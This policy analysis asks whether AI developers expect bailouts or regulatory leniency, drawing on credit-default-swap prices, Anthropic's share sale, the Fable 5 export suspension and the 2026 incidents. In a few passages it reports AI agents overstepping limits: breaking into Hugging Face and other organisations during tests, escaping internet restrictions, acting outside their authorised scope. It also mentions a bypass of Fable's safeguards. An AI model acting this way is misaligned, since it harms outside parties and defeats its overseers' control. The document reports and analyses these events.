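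| Company | Role in AI | Yearly premium per $100 of debt | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing power | $13.14 | 67% |
| SoftBank | Invests in OpenAI | $5.01 | 34% |
| Oracle | Runs data centres for OpenAI | $3.56 | 26% |
| Alphabet | Owns Google, a developer | $0.94 | 8% |

These chances are probably too high, because sellers also charge for bearing the risk. But they are high enough to test how confidently lenders expect a rescue. Write *s* for the premium as a share of the debt, *h* for the rate at which the company would run out of money, *q* for the chance that the state would then repay lenders in full, and *k* for the share they would otherwise recover. Roughly,

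$$s=h\,(1-q)\,(1-k)$$

If lenders expect no rescue, CoreWeave's premium implies a 22% yearly rate of failure. If they saw a 50% chance that the state would repay them, the same premium would imply a rate of 44%. At a 90% chance, the rate would be 219%, which means they would expect the company to run out of money in about five and a half months. CoreWeave's lenders are therefore almost certainly not confident of a rescue, although they may see some chance of one. Alphabet's wealth is enough to explain its low premium, so the premium does not show that its lenders expect a rescue.

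If Huang's return had convinced lenders that the government would back AI debts, CDS premiums should have fallen. *ＡＩ関連企業のＣＤＳ保証料率上昇、キャッシュフローに懸念*, a Reuters report by Westbrook from two days later, found that the relief in the stock market had not reached tech companies' credit. Premiums for Oracle, Alphabet, CoreWeave and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had all reached record highs. Other bad news could have hidden a small effect, but probably not a large one.

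These prices should be read with caution because few people trade the swaps. CNA's *What are credit default swaps and why are investors watching Oracle's?* explains that swaps on even large companies may trade fewer than ten times a day, so a single trade can move the price. Oracle's premium has nearly tripled since that article appeared in December 2025, but some of the demand may come from banks hedging their loans for its data centres. In the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025), analysts said lenders on Oracle-linked construction loans were probably a key driver of the trading. Such hedging makes the premium a poor measure of Oracle's chance of default. The hedging still suggests that the banks doubt a rescue, since a bank sure of repayment would not pay for insurance.

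CoreWeave also has some private support. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy any unsold CoreWeave computing capacity until April 2032. Lenders still demand a very high premium, perhaps because Nvidia has promised to buy the capacity rather than to repay the debt.

We can't infer from this evidence what lenders to OpenAI or Anthropic expect, because a government might let a data-centre company fail and still rescue a developer that the armed forces depend on.

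### Anthropic's share sale

In November 2026 Anthropic showed that a developer can raise an enormous sum without state help. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company and its founders sold more than $107 billion of shares, including a private placement, at a price that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. The shares closed 17% above that price on the first day, then fell sharply on the second, when the technology sector as a whole dropped.

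The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports from the company's filing that Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The share sale raised about $105 billion more. Anthropic can therefore cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over, but only about a quarter of the total, and the rest has to come from future revenue or new investors.

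Investors' enthusiasm is weak evidence that they expect a bailout. A bailout need not protect shareholders, so people who buy shares are mostly betting on profits. The buyers in the private placement also had a motive to keep Anthropic in business, because they would lose a major customer if it failed. They included Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, which make or design the chips that developers use, and the cloud providers Microsoft and Alphabet. Companies like these might well rescue Anthropic before the government had to, and they would have more reason than an ordinary lender to watch how it was run.

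### Could rivals replace a failed developer?

Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a commission in 2010 that the government had rescued banks that were too big to fail because a disorderly failure would have hurt the economy far more than avoiding it cost. People who fear that AI companies may also be too big to fail point to their weight in the stock market. Common Dreams cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI-linked companies make up nearly half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

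Sacks and Altman both replied that rivals would carry on the work. Their argument is fairly convincing for the service itself. A buyer could acquire a failed developer's models in bankruptcy and keep running them, and competitors could hire its staff. Developers rent many of their chips, and the owners could rent those to someone else. Customers would face some disruption, but most could switch to a similar model much faster than a country could replace its largest bank.

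A failed developer's commitments to pay its suppliers are harder to transfer to a buyer. A rival could buy the developer's chips without taking on its contracts, and would offer less if computing power had become cheap. If a developer with $895 billion of commitments failed and its suppliers could find new customers only at half the price, the suppliers would be short by nearly $450 billion, and many of them have borrowed against that income. The strongest pressure for a bailout could therefore come from data-centre owners and their banks.

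The government could lend to the data centres or buy their spare capacity while letting the developer's shareholders lose everything. The prospect of such support might make computing power cheaper, but the developer's owners would still fear failure. Only a rescue that lets the owners keep their company or the staff keep their jobs directly reduces what they have to lose by being careless, though press commentary often also calls support for data centres an AI bailout.

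Sacks's argument is weaker if several developers fail at once, which could happen because they depend on the same investors and suppliers. The Daily Upside cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data-centre operators will need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, while AI revenue will reach only $3.6 trillion. If the shortfall is even half that large, many firms could run short of money in the same year, as banks can when they have all lent to the same industry. Even then, the government would not necessarily have to rescue a developer, because Alphabet or Microsoft might be able to buy what was left.

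On this evidence, no single developer's service appears to make it too big to fail. The industry as a whole may be too big to fail, but a developer's owners could count on a rescue only if they expected it to include their company.

### The state as a shareholder

In 2026 OpenAI discussed giving the US government a stake in the company. Engadget's *Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake in OpenAI* cites a source who said Altman first proposed the idea in 2025. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) describes a July Financial Times report that OpenAI's executives suggested each leading American developer put 5% of its shares into a public fund modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth about $42.6 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might have needed an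 act of Congress.

If OpenAI gave shares to a national fund, the state might become more inclined to support the company later, although the gift itself would not be a bailout because OpenAI would receive no money. Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal* reports that when the U.S. government took nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, the economist Gary Hufbauer said that states tend to give more support to companies they have put money into. A gift of shares puts less public money at risk, but officials may still not want the fund to lose value.

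The same reluctance could make the state a more lenient overseer. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. With a 5% holding, though, the government would lose little compared with the harm from a catastrophe. In the earlier model, an order to halt costs the owners $60 billion, so the fund would lose $3 billion. The order would still be worth that loss if it lowered the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.03 percentage points. The Treasury already has a larger interest in developers' profits, because it taxes them at 21%.

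Officials may not reason this way, because they would see a fall in the fund's value the same afternoon but would not see a catastrophe that had been prevented. If the fund paid dividends to every citizen, voters would feel the loss too.

A fund that held equal shares in every developer would have less reason to protect any one of them. If the government halted one company and its customers moved to the others, the fund would lose little. But it would lose heavily from an order that stopped them all, which may be the only kind that works if several companies have equally dangerous systems.

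State ownership could also make oversight stricter if it gave officials information or a vote. Intel's filing describes the government's holding as passive, with no board seat or information rights, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Such a holding gives the state a financial reason to be lenient but no new way to supervise the company. The government's special share in U.S. Steel carries a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving jobs abroad, which is meant to keep production going. To improve safety oversight, a similar share in an AI developer would have to include the power to block a training run or a release.

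How the state acquires shares may matter more than how many it holds. Trump announced the Intel deal days after calling for the resignation of the company's chief executive, who kept his job. OpenAI's talks took place while the White House was asking the company to limit the release of a new model. A developer that expects a halt might offer shares to improve its relations with the government, and any leniency it then received would be part of the bargain, even if the state's stake were small.

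TEPCO's regulator stayed strict under state ownership, but it was independent of the officials who managed the shares. In the Intel and Nvidia cases, the president negotiated with the companies himself and had great influence over the agencies that oversee them. Under those conditions, a public stake in a developer would probably make the government more lenient, unless Congress gave the decision to halt to a body with no responsibility for the shares.

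### Money and safety choices

Nothing in this record shows that a developer tested less or released a model sooner because it expected a rescue. OpenAI's requests concerned the cost of building, and the swap premiums concern the solvency of its suppliers and backers. The debate over liability is more relevant to safety choices, because damages are supposed to encourage care, but Bessent has only argued, not shown, that liability is the best safeguard.

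Such an effect would be hard to detect even if it existed. A researcher could compare developers' safety work before and after a surprise such as Friar's remark or Huang's return. But the OpenAI retraction came within hours, and in late 2026 developers were also responding to serious incidents and government pressure, so any change in their testing would have several possible causes.

The share sale prompted competing claims about Anthropic's safety, neither of them conclusive. The day before the listing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and to resist business and political pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise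 on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the money strengthened the company's resolve.

Anthropic's voting rules give the promise some support. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a trust separate from the ordinary shareholders elects four of the seven directors, so new investors cannot force the company to hurry. Anthropic could also afford to pause training for a year without state help. It has more than $230 billion available, its revenue and costs were both about $17 billion in the third quarter, and it could keep selling its existing models during the pause. If it shortened its safety tests during that year, the reason would much more likely be fear of being overtaken by a rival than lack of money.

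## Signs that AI developers can expect leniency, and how they have acted

Anthropic could afford to pause, but a developer that expects forbearance doubts that anyone would make it pause. In 2026 American officials mostly said they would not slow AI down, which gave developers reason to expect leniency. In June, however, the same government issued an order that took one of the most capable models off the market for 18 days, which showed that leniency is not guaranteed.

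### Who could stop a developer

An authority can forbear only if it has a power it could choose not to use, and few authorities have such a power over frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that the California and New York laws make developers disclose what their models can do but do not let a regulator halt a release. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company worth a trillion dollars.

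The European Union has gone further. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide turnover, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its recent revenue pace, and can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model in Europe. But Just Security notes that the Act does not specify how far a developer must reduce a risk, so the Commission may struggle to show that a developer has done too little. These powers are also too new for developers to know how readily the Commission will use them.

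European lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties mostly concern uses of AI such as screening job applicants, not the training of frontier models, so the delay is weak evidence that the Commission would be lenient with a dangerous model.

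### Washington against the states

The US government has tried to stop states from regulating developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that required the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original.

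Utah gave way to White House pressure before its bill became law. A Republican legislator proposed that developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and a House committee approved the bill without dissent. In February the White House told the state's Senate leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

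Congress has been less accommodating to AI developers. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year freeze, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing it. The leading House bill originally would have barred states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, but one of its two authors is now rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand.

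Overriding the state laws would remove little direct restraint, because regulators cannot use them to halt anything. Regulators would mainly lose information, including reports of warning incidents that they might otherwise act on. Fewer authorities would also be able to act. Federal agencies hurried to finish with HSBC partly because New York's regulator might have moved first. If a developer answered only to the federal government, it would need to stay on good terms with just one administration.

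### The accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump said that the United States should not "stifle" AI. The same day he and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company is to set up internal controls on its models and a team to check those controls, use an external auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports.

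Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed in December to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January.

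Such an accord can encourage some care even without a threat of restraint, since managers may not want an auditor to embarrass them in front of their board. But the board can ignore the auditor, and a company that misses the deadline faces no penalty. A developer could easily read the accord as a promise of forbearance in return for self-policing, although the text leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

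### The argument from China

Officials often justify leniency by pointing to China. The White House's *AI Action Plan* describes the United States as racing for global dominance in AI. Trump postponed an order on frontier models in May because he worried that a policy like it could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reports. The version he signed in June asked developers for a month's access to new models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

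The argument that a halt would let Chinese developers overtake American ones makes leniency more credible, because it gives the government a reason to hold back that still applies after an incident. The argument is weaker when the halt is shorter or the American lead is larger. A three-month halt would leave American developers ahead if they led by a year, but not if they led by two months.

The argument is also much weaker against halting one company than against halting the whole industry, because the company's American rivals would keep working. A government worried about China is therefore least willing to order every developer to stop, even when their systems are equally dangerous.

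However, competition with China can also justify restraint. The June suspension was based on a fear that hostile foreigners would misuse American models. The administration also applies the argument inconsistently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If that dialogue led both countries to restrain their developers, the argument would be much weaker.

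### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a more heavily guarded version of Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organisations because it was good at finding security flaws. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), required it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models available.

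The government therefore caused the suspension, although it did not formally order a worldwide shutdown. The two sides disagree about the reason. Sacks, by then no longer the White House's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

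Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. Outsiders therefore have little basis for deciding who was right.

The legal basis is easier to establish. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a company to get a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The June directive was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

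Whether the law stretches that far is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited two provisions:

- *15 C.F.R. § 744.22*, a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter nevertheless covered foreigners of every nationality.
- *50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)*, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

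American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model, and the department had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument. Rozenshtein, however, found the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face.

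The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. It had already let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic said it would give federal reviewers access to future models before release and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the department.

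The suspension cost Anthropic much less than the threshold in the earlier model. With that model's invented numbers, forbearance mattered more than a bailout only if restraint cost the owners more than $12.5 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the following quarter was about $17 billion, or $185 million a day. At that rate, losing all its revenue for 18 days would have cost the company about $3.3 billion, and it kept selling its other AI models throughout.

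Fear of another suspension could cost Anthropic's owners far more than the first suspension did. Bove noted that the government's ability to switch off the company's models was a concern for its planned share sale. But investors valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion in November, compared with $965 billion in May. They evidently thought that the risk was small or that the company's growth more than made up for it.

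The most useful lesson for other developers was that an assurance in one policy does not stop the government from acting under another law. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Commerce then demanded a licence under a different law. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, and the company released it only to approved customers. OpenAI was not under an order to do so, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that refused a government request.

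Developers may still find it hard to predict what would provoke the next order. The benchmarks that determine which models the June order covers are classified, and Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*, thought the government might never publish them. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to release its framework for reviewing models. Until it does, the public cannot tell whether a review is strict or lenient.

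### Restraint that has little to do with safety

As in the two-round banking model, government restraint encourages care only if careful developers are less likely to face it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not meet that condition. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department cited national security, but the refusal itself limited how people could use a powerful system. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June.

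The Fable suspension is harder to classify. Officials named a specific fault, and AI-assisted hacking is a real danger. But the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials didn't only want to punish Anthropic. They probably acted both out of concern about hacking and out of a wish to punish the company.

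A developer that cannot tell which motive matters more may misdirect its spending. Suppose it has $5 billion to spend on avoiding a restraint that would cost its owners $60 billion. The safety programme from the earlier model lowers the chance of restraint by 10 percentage points, which is worth $6 billion. If lobbying, a gift of shares to a public fund or a military contract on terms more favourable to the government lowered it by 15 points, that would be worth $9 billion. The developer would then buy political goodwill instead of the safety programme, and a catastrophe would be as likely as before.

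### What the authorities did after the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 tested the authorities' willingness to act, because this time developers' systems had intruded on outsiders. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI's agents also opened files on an Australian government portal and, according to the Associated Press, probed US government sites. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. In October, one of its test models submitted visa applications.

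These were warning incidents, but the main American responses were mild:

| When (2026) | Authority | What it did | Known cost to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley | Opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach | Answering questions |
| 29 September | White House | Signed the accord | Auditors and internal teams |
| 30 September | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others | Legal costs |
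| Mid-October | Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force | Warned companies to report incidents and commissioned a study of the risks | None known |
| 5 November | Justice Department | Announced a task force to coordinate AI cases | None known |
| 12 November | White House task force | Advised agencies to be flexible towards companies that report incidents | None; a benefit |
| 3 December | White House task force | Agreed dates with the accord's signatories | Auditors and internal teams |

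No fine or halt order over these incidents has become public. The FTC's investigation could still lead to a penalty. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so it was not a response to that incident.

The task force discussed no new laws or rules, and its warning, though severe in tone, concerned how companies handle an incident afterwards. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders as refusing to tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". A developer might conclude that it can have an accident without serious consequences as long as it reports the accident promptly. That arrangement would be reasonable if some authority could then stop the dangerous work, as the FAA can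 ground an aircraft whose pilot has reported a fault.

The threat of prosecution is also uncertain. The June executive order told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking law generally punishes intentional access, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a memorandum under which prosecutors should notify the new task force, if it asks, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. The task force also advises on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". Coordination could produce stronger cases, but it also gives this one office the chance to stop them.

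Fable lost all its users in June over a fault that, according to Anthropic, had harmed nobody. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, but OpenAI received no known order to stop anything. If how developers are treated depended mainly on the harm done, OpenAI should have fared worse than Anthropic.

The difference may have explanations other than leniency. Anthropic said that Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, so cutting off access removed the supposed danger at once. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, and export controls are poorly suited to stopping a training run inside the United States. It is not obvious that any federal agency could have ordered such a halt quickly. Strictly speaking, an agency that lacks the power to act is not showing forbearance, but a developer that expects no order has the same freedom either way. OpenAI had also contained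 the agents and paused some of its training before officials had to decide what to do, so there was less for officials to order.

Developers cannot assume that the leniency will last. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lau and colleagues report that the party's plans include oversight of how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A business leaders' group has proposed letting the government halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Trump can veto such a law for another two years, but a company deciding now how to train a model it will sell in 2029 has to guess what the next president will do.

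### The pauses that nobody ordered

A developer that cared only about money and was sure of leniency would stop training only if stopping paid. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026:

- On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused one late stage of training its newest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
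- On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, as the Press Trust of India reported.
- On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

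Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

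Fear of government restraint could explain the summer's pauses. The Fable suspension had begun only weeks earlier, and a company that pauses voluntarily can choose when to resume. If a two-week pause lowered the chance of a $60 billion halt by one percentage point, it would be worth $600 million to the owners. But Trump kept promising not to slow the industry, and OpenAI announced its broadest pause days before the White House asked only for self-policing.

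A more practical motive is to avoid liability. OpenAI's agents had already attacked outsiders and could do so again if the company changed nothing. The victims could sue, and a developer as rich as OpenAI would have to pay the damages itself.

Customers also influenced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, at least indirectly. A business that gives an AI agent access to its computers wants the agent to stay within its instructions, so the model may simply have been a bad product. OpenAI could wait because it had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

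Anthropic had its share sale to protect. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a scandal that lowered its share price by 1% would have cost its owners $15 billion, probably much more than a few weeks of partial pauses would have. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares too.

The companies' leaders may also have been sincerely worried. In September Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on the industry to coordinate its pace, and Altman agreed. While protesting the Fable order, Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. A company hoping only for leniency would hardly ask for that. However, a rule binding every developer would also keep rivals from overtaking Anthropic while it was being careful, so its request does not prove that concern outweighed commercial interest.

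Rivalry normally discourages pauses, as Anthropic's February policy change shows, and it may explain why the August pauses were short and partial. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after lifting the hold on its largest run. Pausing may also have been easier because both companies slowed down at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, although Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

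### Too few companies to tell

A researcher would have to compare developers that feared restraint with similar ones that did not to separate these motives. The United States has about five frontier developers, and all of them saw the same events. OpenAI and Anthropic have too much in common to be a useful comparison. Both had serious incidents, faced an FTC investigation, were under government pressure in June, planned to sell shares and had leaders who spoke publicly about the dangers. Any of these could explain why they paused.

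Such a small group can also easily produce false patterns. If two of five developers pause, there are ten possible pairs, so an irrelevant trait shared by exactly two companies has a one-in-ten chance of matching the pausing pair. A researcher who checks ten such traits should expect about one to match by luck. Even Dam and Koetter, with records of thousands of German banks, could say little about the rarest kinds of intervention.

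Comparing the same companies before and after the Fable suspension would not help much either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face 11 days after Fable returned, so nobody can tell whether the pauses in August were a response to the government's order or to the breach. The companies' own explanations are unreliable evidence, because a developer that feared its regulator would prefer to say it acted out of concern for safety.

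Internal records of what managers expected officials to do would be much more informative. So would evidence of a costly precaution that outsiders were unlikely to notice, because neither fear of restraint nor concern for reputation gives a company much reason to take one. The date a developer resumes work may also be informative. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would restart the training it paused in September only when it was confident of its additional safeguards. If it restarted as soon as an investigation closed, with the safeguards unfinished, fear of restraint would look like the better explanation for the pause.
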